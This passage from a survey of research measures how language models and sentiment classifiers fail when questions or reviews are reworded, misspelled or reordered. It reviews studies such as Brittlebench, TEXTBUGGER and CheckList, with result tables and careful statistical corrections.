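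Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, build on both studies with a harsher test of newer models. They trained a small language model to paraphrase factual questions. It earned a reward only if another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the meaning unchanged, and it earned more if the new wording made a question answering model give a wrong answer. For the test itself, they used only questions that each model had already answered correctly. These are the results on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions:

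| Model | Right in the original wording | Of these, wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 30.4% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 32.9% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.0% | 24.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.8% | 25.3% |

The worst-case figures in the last column are lower than chance alone would produce. If each paraphrase had an independent 9.8 per cent chance of misleading GPT-5, at least one of five would do so on about 40 per cent of questions. For DeepSeek-V3 the same calculation gives 86 per cent, nearly twice the observed figure. The failures therefore cluster on certain questions, while on many others no rewording causes a failure.

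Some of these failures may not be caused by the paraphrase. A model that answered correctly by chance the first time could easily answer wrongly the second time, even if the wording stayed the same.

### Flips that an average hides

On PopQA, another set of factual questions, GPT-5 answered 9,912 correctly, or 69.5 per cent. When each of those questions was paraphrased once, GPT-5 got about 725 of them (7.3 per cent) wrong. Yu and colleagues left out the questions that a model first got wrong, so they did not count wrong answers that became right after a paraphrase. If paraphrasing had also corrected 725 of GPT-5's roughly 4,350 wrong answers, its score would still have been 69.5 per cent, even though about 1,450 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

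### The order of the options

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice, and the model replies with a letter. Its choice can then depend on the order of the options, which has nothing to do with the question. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly in any order and picks the first option on the other 40. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, it gets 10 of those 40 right and scores 70. Moving every right answer to the first position raises its score to 100, and moving them all to the last position lowers it to 60.

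A model may favour the first option in a multiple-choice list or the letter "A" itself. A tester can tell these preferences apart by shuffling the options while keeping the letters in order, then changing the letters while keeping the options in place. Romanou and colleagues list two earlier studies that separate the two preferences. They also list a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues, which found that changing the order of the answers can lower accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. However, reordering can change the meaning of options that refer to others by letter, such as "both A and B".

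People are also sensitive to the order of options, at least when they give opinions. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* reports that reversing the options of a 2024 survey question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing one category by about 4.4 percentage points. The same reversal lowered a Mistral model's share by about 10.6 points and changed the shares of three other models by half a point or less. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) cites a study of questions about values in which larger models were generally steadier, but the order of the options affected every model. These shifts are not errors, because opinion questions have no right answer, but a model that changes its answer to an exam question because the options moved must be wrong at least once.

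### Which changes do most harm

The most systematic recent test of altered questions is Brittlebench, the work of Romanou and colleagues already cited for its measure of brittleness. It applies four groups of changes to existing benchmarks:

- Word-level changes include typos, deleted function words, merged or split words, and extra spaces.
- Padding puts extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at both ends of the prompt.
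- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

The table gives the loss in percentage points from the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, for five of the eight models:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
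| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score. The largest loss, 21.6 points, came from padding the prompts of a small open model, and it matches the paper's headline figure of about 21 per cent. Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones. Their results support this for word-level changes but not for padding, which lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and the six open models' scores by between 5.4 and 21.6. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest average loss of the eight. GPT-5 lost more than some of the open models and was the only one whose score clearly fell with paraphrasing,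 but the researchers ran it with as little reasoning as it allows.

The typos were also much more frequent than in ordinary writing. The default setting gives each word a 50 per cent chance of being altered, whereas only about 2 per cent of the English words were misspelled in the Reddit posts that Peters and Martins used for translation. Even so, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by only about 2 per cent.

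The effects of changes can compound. When the researchers applied two in a row to MMLU questions, the score of Qwen3 8B fell by as much as 45 per cent, and the size of the drop depended on their order. The changes rarely failed the validity check. When they did, it was because, for example, splitting the phrase "greater than" obscured a logical relation or deleting "of" made a quantity ambiguous.

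The brittleness score, which separates unstable answers from hard questions, can describe a benchmark as well as a model. On MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more than half the variance in correctness came from the form of the question. On the other four benchmarks, most of it came from difficulty. Romanou and colleagues suspect that today's models have reached a similar level of knowledge on MMLU and GPQA, and so now differ mainly in how stable their answers are.

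A model that guessed independently on every version of every question would also look extremely brittle, because nearly all the variance would fall between versions of the same question. This matters most for GPQA, where the questions are hard and the models had to reply with a letter. The share of variance due to form therefore cannot by itself show whether a model can answer a question but fails when it is reworded, or could never answer it.

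### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

A model can also lose points because it replies in a form that the scoring program does not accept. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the spacing of multiple-choice prompts, for example by adding a space after "Answer:". On questions about everyday knowledge, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 62.1 to 34.3 per cent, and Gemma 3 1B's fell from 43.0 per cent to zero.

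Even random choices would earn some points on a multiple-choice test, so Gemma, with a score of zero, had evidently stopped producing answers that the program could match. The researchers then restricted the output. At each step they subtracted a penalty from the probability of every piece of text that was not an allowed answer, then added up the remaining scores over the steps and took the highest total. With this restriction and a prompt that listed the permitted answers, Gemma's score recovered to over 40 per cent and Llama's to 56.1 per cent. The new prompt alone did not restore the scores.

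Most of this loss therefore came from errors in the format of the reply rather than in the choice of answer. Similar errors may explain part of the drop in small models' performance when padding was added in Brittlebench. A person reading the replies might hardly notice these errors, but they would break a program that expects a single letter.

### Typing errors across tasks

Zhao and colleagues, whose keyboard-based typing errors also disturbed translation, added the same errors to reading questions, exam questions, school arithmetic and language inference. In language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They altered 10, 40 or 70 per cent of the words but left numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words, so that a model could not fail an arithmetic problem because a quantity had changed.

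The Qwen models' average arithmetic score fell from around 40 per cent on clean text to around 27 per cent when 70 per cent of the words contained errors. Their language inference scores barely changed when 10 per cent of the words contained errors. The researchers conclude that errors reduce performance most on reasoning tasks, which seems plausible, since misreading one word early in a calculation can make every later step wrong.

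The contrast depends on the kind of error and on how one allows for guessing, however. These are the percentages that one model, Gemma 3 4B, scored in an experiment on English, German, French and Hindi:

| Task | Score from guessing | Keyboard-based errors, 10% of words | Keyboard-based errors, 70% | Arbitrary errors, 10% | Arbitrary errors, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 33 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 56.3 | 40.7 |
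| Reading questions | 25 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| Exam questions | 25 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 30.6 |
| Arithmetic | about 0 | 53.8 | 38.8 | 46.9 | 12.0 |

With arbitrary errors, arithmetic scores collapsed. With the more realistic keyboard-based errors, they fell 15.0 points between the two levels, compared with 12.6 for language inference. But guessing gets a third of the inference questions right and almost no arithmetic problems. Gemma lost 56 per cent of its margin over guessing in language inference and 28 per cent in arithmetic. The simpler task therefore appears more robust partly because guessing keeps its scores from falling as far.

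Larger models were somewhat more robust in two of the three families. With errors in 10 per cent of words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent of its average score and the largest lost 3.7 per cent. The smallest OLMo model lost 9.5 per cent and the largest 4.3 per cent, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7 per cent. Neither training on instructions nor adding more worked examples to the prompt made models more robust, although both generally raised scores on clean text.

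The language of the question made a large difference, so a test in English alone would have missed much of the problem. At the 10 per cent level, the Gemma models' average over all tasks rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian. The Qwen models lost 17.5 per cent of their score in Bengali. On harder competition mathematics in five languages, Qwen models again did worse as errors accumulated, usually with the largest losses in Bengali and Russian.

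### Easy questions, asked again and again

For the models of late 2026, the best evidence is Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark from Google DeepMind. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly four times (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 per cent of single attempts correct and 92.4 per cent of families passed. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 per cent of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 per cent, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6 per cent.

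The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts correctly but passed only 85.8 per cent of families on average. Independent errors would have reduced that to about 61 per cent, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families, like the failures on paraphrased facts. The top five also solved every family under a looser rule that requires only one success in four attempts, so they could find the answers in the difficult families, but not reliably. Faisal reports that the variants in a family can also change the objects or the layout, so wording may explain only part of this.

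*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports 316 prompts with images and 228 with text only. Misperceived images caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Since 58 per cent of the prompts had images, a model was roughly twice as likely to fail on a prompt with an image as on one without. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 per cent of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 per cent. One prompt was to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them.

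The remaining 27 per cent of wrong answers are more relevant to reworded questions. The text prompts include manipulating symbols by a strict rule and obeying an instruction that forbids the most natural reply. People who use a model only for written questions can expect fewer failures than the overall figures suggest.

The results also do not show that people are more reliable than the models. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, below the best models. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would answer four questions in a row correctly 68 per cent of the time.

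### Paraphrases written by a model

A program can paraphrase thousands of questions cheaply, but its paraphrases may be easier or harder than the ones people write. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases for Brittlebench, and they lowered the open models' scores by at most 1.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing model may standardise a question's language and so make it easier, or that models may do better on text written by models. They also cite Sun and colleagues, who found that instructions reworded by people consistently lowered scores. A small loss on machine-made paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle questions as people word them.

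Yu and colleagues trained their paraphrasing program to cause failures, so its paraphrases are likely to err in the other direction. If a paraphrase subtly changes the question and DeepSeek-V3, which checks validity, misses the change, the program gets the same reward as for a real failure. Training therefore favours changes of meaning that DeepSeek-V3 misses. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-5 failed on only 4.5 per cent of the questions after one paraphrase, and a few missed changes of meaning could account for much of that. They matter less to the result for Qwen2.5-3B, which failed on 32.1 per cent of the same questions.

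Asking a model to paraphrase cautiously does not solve the problem, because paraphrases that stay close to the original are almost certain to be valid but test very little. DeepSeek-V3 accepted more than 98 per cent of the paraphrases from two Qwen3 models, but many were nearly copies of the original.

Huang and colleagues show a more careful way to use a model. They had one rewrite political statements in four specific grammatical forms, such as the passive, and then checked every rewrite by hand. Of 239 statements, 194 had a valid passive version. They also asked each question 30 times, which allowed them to divide the variation in a model's answers into three parts:

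total variation = differences between statements + differences between wordings + differences between repeats.

Brittlebench ran each version once, so it cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. In a separate experiment using a seven-point agreement scale, changing the grammar of a prompt typically moved Gemma 3 4B's answers by 0.6 to 1.2 points, while repeating the same prompt moved them by 0.2 to 0.4. Chance therefore does not explain the effect of wording in that model. The questions asked for opinions, but the same design would work for questions with right answers.

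### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning step by step before answering may help a model recognize that "nosie" means "noise" or that two wordings ask the same thing. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Step-by-step reasoning clearly raised accuracy, correcting about 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but it reduced the average loss from the altered wording only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The reasoning was also worse on the altered questions, according to the model that judged it, and worse reasoning went with lower accuracy.

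Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual perception. If a model miscounts the objects in a picture, more reasoning cannot easily correct the count while the model keeps relying on the same misreading of the picture.

Results on factual questions are mixed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, is built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3. After one paraphrase, R1 lost fewer of its correct answers than V3 on SimpleQuestions (24.1 against 32.9 per cent) and slightly fewer on TruthfulQA (20.8 against 22.5), but more on PopQA (43.8 against 36.8). The comparison is rough because each model was tested only on the questions it had first answered correctly, so the two sets of questions differ.

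## Sentiment analysis of reworded sentences

A program that rewords a film review can lose the adjective that carried the opinion. This may change the correct label, in which case a classifier that changes its answer is wrongly counted as brittle. Measured brittleness in sentiment analysis therefore depends heavily on how the program altered the text and on whether people still gave the altered text its original label.

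### Paraphrases with a chosen sentence structure

In 2018 Iyyer and colleagues built a program that takes a sentence and a grammatical structure, and tries to express the same meaning in that structure. Training it required many pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures, so they used a collection of over 50 million pairs made by back-translation. A network had translated the Czech half of a Czech–English collection into English, and each translation was paired with the existing English sentence, which had roughly the same meaning.

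A parser then worked out the structure of every sentence. For "She drove home." it gives

(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.)),

where S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase, and the inner labels mark a pronoun, a past-tense verb and a noun. A template keeps only the top two levels of this tree, here a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Paraphrasing a new sentence takes four steps:

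1. The user picks a template, such as a sentence that opens with a prepositional phrase.
2. One network expands the template into a full tree, using the tree of the original sentence as a guide.
3. Another network writes the paraphrase word by word, drawing on the original sentence and the new tree.
4. A filter removes paraphrases that share too few words with the original or whose sentence vectors lie too far from it.

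The researchers split the job between two networks because a single network given only a template often lost the original meaning and produced short, formulaic sentences. Even with two networks, only 51.6 per cent of the finished paraphrases matched the requested template exactly, and some templates don't suit some sentences at all.

### How many sentences broke

The classifier, an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions, scored 83.1 per cent on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank test set. For each sentence in the development set, the program tried ten randomly chosen templates. A sentence counted as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly but mislabelled at least one paraphrase.

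By this measure, 41.8 per cent of the development sentences broke. Plain back-translation through Czech broke only 20.2 per cent, using its ten most likely results. Back-translation mostly replaces words and leaves the sentence structure alone. For example, it broke one sentence by changing an actor's "frailty" to "weakness".

If the classifier was about as accurate on the development set as on the test set, the 41.8 per cent amounts to half of the sentences it first classified correctly. That is a worst-case figure over as many as ten paraphrases of each sentence, so a user who rewords a sentence once would see fewer failures. For example, if each paraphrase had an independent 7 per cent chance of misleading the classifier, at least one of ten would mislead it for about half of the sentences.

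### How many paraphrases kept their label

Iyyer and colleagues had online workers label 100 of the misleading paraphrases as positive or negative, with three workers for each paraphrase. The workers' answers matched the original label 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 68.1 per cent for paraphrases made by back-translation.

In one published example, the paraphrase changes the meaning of a film review. The original calls the film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" that makes its characters entirely convincing even when the script is not. The paraphrase begins "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style", omits "moody" and "heartbreaking", and replaces "even when" with "when". It now gives faint praise to an unnamed person and criticizes the script. The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which is not clearly an error.

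The simplest correction multiplies the two figures:

0.418 × 0.771 ≈ 0.32.

On this estimate, about 32 per cent of the sentences broke on a valid paraphrase, and about 14 per cent did with back-translation. But the 77.1 per cent is a share of paraphrases and the 41.8 per cent is a share of sentences, and a sentence with several misleading paraphrases is still broken if only one of them is valid. If every broken sentence had two misleading paraphrases, and their validity were independent, 1 − 0.229², or 95 per cent, of the broken sentences would have at least one valid one, and the corrected figure would be almost 40 per cent.

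Guessing pushes the estimate the other way. The workers had two labels to choose from, so a paraphrase that had lost all its sentiment would still get the original label about half the time. If s is the share of paraphrases that clearly kept their sentiment and people guessed on the rest, then

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.771, so s ≈ 0.54.

That would bring the share of broken sentences down to about 23 per cent. People also disagree about some unaltered reviews, and the experiment had no control group to measure how often. The true figure could plausibly be between the low twenties and about 40 per cent. Even the bottom of that range is a serious failure rate for a classifier that scored 83.1 per cent, though it is not much more than half the published rate.

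### Synonyms chosen by search

Replacing single words leaves less room for a clause to go missing. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews from the website IMDb with 90 per cent accuracy. Their program needed only the classifier's outputs. It altered a review one word at a time:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms.
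2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in a collection of word vectors.
3. A language model keeps the four that fit the surrounding words best.
4. The program inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

Ordinary word vectors are unreliable for finding synonyms, because words with opposite meanings, such as "worst" and "better", often occur in similar contexts. The researchers therefore used vectors that had been adjusted to bring synonyms together. The program made 60 altered versions of a review, then combined pairs of the most effective ones by taking each word from one version or the other. It altered the results again and repeated the process for up to 20 rounds, changing at most a fifth of the review's words.

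The search succeeded on 97 per cent of 1,000 reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, and changed 14.7 per cent of the words on average. A search that made the best single replacement each time, without combining versions, succeeded on 52 per cent. In one negative review, "terrible acting" and "terrible plot" became "horrific acting" and "horrific plot", and "kids" became "youngsters", with a few similar changes. The classifier went from 78 per cent confidence in "negative" to 60 per cent in "positive", although "horrific" is at least as negative as "terrible".

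Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3 per cent of their answers matched the original label. Multiplying again gives about 90 per cent. The correction is simpler here than for the paraphrases, because the search produces one altered text per review.

The volunteers also rated how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, averaging 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects to such ratings because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. It recommends asking directly whether the meaning has changed. The volunteers' labels are better evidence of brittleness in sentiment analysis than their similarity ratings.

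### Misspelled reviews and commercial services

The classifiers in those experiments were small research networks. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked ten sentiment services and models that companies offered to the public. Their program first finds the sentences that contribute most to the service's answer. It then ranks the words in those sentences by how much the service's confidence drops when each word is removed, the same measure that Feng and colleagues applied to questions.

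The attack starts with the most important word and tries five edits: adding a space inside the word, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, and replacing the whole word with a near neighbour. It keeps the edit that does the most harm and moves on to the next word. It stops when the label changes, or fails if a separate network rates the text as too different from the original.

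These are the results, in per cent, on IMDb reviews for five of the ten targets. The last column gives the success rate after a spell-checker corrected the altered reviews.

| Target | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Success of the attack | Words changed | Success after spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 85.3 | 70.1 | 1.9 | 22.2 |
| IBM | 89.6 | 97.1 | 8.6 | 27.1 |
| Microsoft | 89.6 | 100.0 | 5.7 | 32.2 |
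| Amazon | 75.3 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 20.8 |
| Facebook's fastText | 86.7 | 85.4 | 5.0 | 21.1 |

The 1.2 per cent figure for Amazon's service amounts to two or three words in a 200-word review. One negative film review was classified as positive after the program put a space in "weak" and replaced one letter in each of "terrible" and "Unfortunately" with a similar-looking digit. A network with a fixed vocabulary treats such words as unknown, so they no longer count towards a negative classification.

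The alterations barely changed how people labelled the texts. Li and colleagues had 297 online workers label 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, drawn from film reviews and online comments. The workers gave the original label to 94.9 per cent of the altered texts and 95.5 per cent of the unaltered ones. This is stronger evidence of validity than in the other two experiments, because the unaltered texts show how often people would have disagreed with the original labels without any alterations.

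The near-perfect success rates come from choosing the right words to damage. When the researchers changed a random 10 per cent of the words, they misled their own three classifiers on fewer than 3 per cent of the reviews. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for commercial services, tested in late 2019 by randomly swapping two neighbouring letters in tweets about airlines. Microsoft's output changed appreciably for 5.6 per cent of the tweets, Google's for 10.2 per cent and Amazon's for 10.4 per cent. The tweets had no labels, so some of these changes may have been corrections.

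A seller has a motive to run such a search against a site that ranks products by their reviews. All these figures come from tests of the services as they were in 2018 and 2019. The companies told Li and colleagues that their next versions would fix the faults.

### Stricter checks of validity

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Earlier work on such attacks had often neglected human judgement.

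The participants recognised 60.3 per cent of the altered texts as the work of a computer, and the study concludes that existing attacks are not effective in practice where people interact with language systems. Detection matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but a model that mislabels an awkward sentence has still made an error.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) applied a strict rule of validity to attacks on several language tasks, including two-way sentiment on the Stanford sentences. It threw out altered texts that had changed their meaning and also those on which the annotators could not agree. The share rejected is

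filter rate = 1 − (success after checking / success before checking).

The filter rate was above 85 per cent for most attacks, and every attack succeeded on fewer than 11 per cent of texts after checking. An attack that misled a model on 60 per cent of texts and had a filter rate of 85 per cent would succeed on 9 per cent after checking.

These results do not invalidate the earlier ones, because rejecting every ambiguous text removes some that most readers would still label correctly, and the character edits in *TEXTBUGGER* passed a properly controlled test. But a high success rate for word replacement means little until people have labelled the reworded texts and those labels have been compared with their labels for the originals.

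### Training on altered text

Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased the training sentences with the same templates, added the paraphrases to the training data and retrained the classifier. The share of broken sentences fell from 41.8 to 31.4 per cent, while test accuracy stayed at 83 per cent. They point out that the gain may not extend to sentence structures outside those templates. Training on back-translated sentences barely reduced breakage, from 20.2 to 20.0 per cent, and accuracy slipped to 82.3 per cent.

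Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to their 25,000 training reviews. The retrained network labelled nearly all of those 1,000 correctly but was no more robust on the test set. One reason may be that 1,000 examples cover very few of the possible combinations of synonyms. Another may be that a search adapts to the network it attacks, so it can find weaknesses that remain after retraining. The paraphrasing program, by contrast, produces the same kinds of sentence whatever the classifier does, so a classifier can learn to handle them.

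The same remedy looked much better against character edits. After Li and colleagues added 2,000 altered texts to the training data, their LSTM misclassified 11.6 per cent of altered IMDb reviews, whereas the original attack had succeeded on 86.7 per cent. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 90.7 to 88.6 per cent. But classifying these altered reviews is an easier test than withstanding a new search for edits that fool the retrained network.

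Spell-checking needs no retraining, and it stopped most of the attacks on commercial services. But it corrected fewer than a tenth of the whole-word replacements, because replacing "foolish" with "silly" doesn't create a spelling mistake. An attacker who expected a spell-checker could use more word replacements.

### Small edits that should change the label

A classifier could pass every test described so far by ignoring small edits. To catch this overstability, researchers make small changes that alter the correct label and check whether the output changes too.

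Ribeiro and colleagues included such tests in CheckList, a method that borrows from the way engineers test software one function at a time. A tester writes a pattern, such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", and a program fills it with every combination of words from prepared lists. Google's service failed on 76.4 per cent of the sentences from that pattern. The researchers also tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, after training both further on film reviews. These are the failure rates for some of the negation tests, in per cent:

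| Example | Right label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

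The researchers chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so the table doesn't measure overall quality, but it does show how much an ordinary test can miss. About 18 per cent of the Stanford validation sentences contain a negation, and on those BERT scored 91.5 per cent and RoBERTa 93.9. Reviewers who write "not" usually leave other clues to their opinion, which are probably enough for a classifier, but the CheckList sentences have few such clues.

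Microsoft's sentiment team had already tested its service on standard datasets and with its own negation tests, but in a session of about five hours with CheckList, it found many faults it had not known about. A later study in the same style, *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), found that DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, misclassified every sentence in one set of negated sentences. A large RoBERTa model classified 76.87 per cent of them correctly. Both models had scored above 90 per cent on the Stanford sentences.

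### Reviews rewritten to say the opposite

Sentences generated from a pattern are short and artificial. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to reverse the opinion in real IMDb reviews while changing as little as possible. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added "supposed to be" before "fantastic" or put sarcastic quotation marks around a compliment. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2 per cent.

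They trained several classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both. These are the accuracies in per cent for a support vector machine that only counts words, an LSTM and BERT:

| Training reviews | Word counts, original | Word counts, revised | LSTM, original | LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
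| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

After training on original reviews, the word counter was no better than guessing on revised ones, and the LSTM was only slightly better than guessing. One reason may be that the word-counting classifiers gave "romantic" a positive weight and "horror" a negative one, because reviewers in this collection tended to prefer romances. When a worker turned a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, the word "horror" stayed. In the combined training data, such words occur about equally often with both labels, so they no longer help predict the label. BERT lost only about 5 points on the revised reviews, possibly because pretraining on other text had made it less dependent on the quirks of this collection.

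Doubling the number of original reviews raised the LSTM's score on revised reviews by only 4 points, while adding the same number of revised ones raised it by 36. Some of that gain may come from learning the workers' habits. The workers often inserted words such as "great" and "amazing", and BERT could tell a revised review from an original one 77.3 per cent of the time. But the combined training also helped on reviews that no worker had revised. Compared with training on the same number of original film reviews, it raised the LSTM's score on Amazon product reviews from 65.9 to 82.7 per cent and BERT's from 80.0 to 85.1, though one other network did slightly worse.

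Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers rather than paid workers make the edits for *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a test example together with slightly altered versions that usually have a different right answer. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the opposite in method, because adversarial edits keep the right answer and try to change the system's output. The researchers made their edits without consulting any system, so the results don't depend on one network's peculiar weaknesses.

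On IMDb, BERT scored 93.8 per cent on the original test and 84.2 per cent on 488 reviews edited to reverse their sentiment. People scored 94.3 and 93.9 per cent, so the edits had not made the reviews noticeably harder to judge. BERT labelled both versions of a review correctly in 77.8 per cent of cases. That is about as low as its two separate scores allow, so it almost never got both versions wrong. To do so, it would have had to change its label in the wrong direction. In nearly all its failures, about 22 per cent of pairs, it gave opposite reviews the same label and so got exactly one right.

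As Gardner and colleagues say, a contrast set can reveal faults but cannot show that a system has none. A system that handles every edit in the set may still fail on edits that nobody thought of.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A large language model does sentiment analysis by following a written instruction, so the wording of the instruction can cause failures as well as the wording of the review. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspected that models associate certain patterns of parts of speech (such as adverb, verb, name, verb) with certain topics because the two occur together in training. In their standard example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern and no meaning.

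The researchers first trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 facts, deliberately giving each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The version with 13 billion weights then completed 94 per cent of facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40 per cent in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. When they replaced key words in the usual pattern with antonyms, so that the sentence no longer expressed the fact, the model still gave the trained answer 93 per cent of the time. Because the researchers had assigned the patterns themselves, this is good evidence that such training can make a model rely more on a sentence's form than on its meaning.

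To look for the same fault in finished models, they used tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral, and instruction templates from FlanV2, a public collection for teaching models to follow instructions:

1. They gave the model each tweet with various templates and noted which ones led to the right label.
2. For that tweet, they called the successful templates "in-domain" and the others "cross-domain". They left out tweets that the model got right with every template.
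3. They reworded each template with synonyms, with antonyms, or with random words of the same parts of speech, all of which keep the pattern. They also wrote a paraphrase with a new pattern.
4. They compared accuracy on the two groups of reworded templates.

A model that relies on the pattern should do well in-domain even with antonyms or random words, but much worse cross-domain. In the table, each arrow goes from in-domain accuracy to cross-domain accuracy.

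| Model | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |

With synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy roughly halved. Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 0.33, which is what guessing among three labels would give, and fell by two thirds with antonyms. Shaib and colleagues describe Llama's results as relatively unchanged, which fits its language inference scores (0.84 and 0.81 with synonyms) much better than its sentiment scores.

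The drops are hard to interpret because step 2 sorts the templates that worked into one group and those that failed into the other. A model that is sensitive to wording for any reason would do better on close rewordings of the first group, even if parts of speech had no effect. The other columns only partly support the explanation. OLMo-2 scored 0.15 in-domain with random words, so the right pattern was not enough for it to find the label.

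The test may also have been very small. All of Llama's in-domain scores are multiples of one sixth and its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth, as they would be with six and nine prompts. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that those models trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. The experiment with assigned patterns gives much firmer evidence of what can happen in training, but it doesn't show how often this has happened in the models people use.

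### Rewording tests from 2026

The closest tests from 2026 use tasks other than sentiment analysis. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) changed either the words or the sentence structure of benchmark questions while keeping their meaning, and tested 23 language models on the results. On SQuAD, new words lowered the average F1 by 3.38 points and new structures by 2.72. On exam questions from MMLU, the drop from new words was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models. In the 2018 experiment on film reviews, new structures did more harm than new words, but that comparison counted the worst of up to ten paraphrases and used a far weaker classifier.

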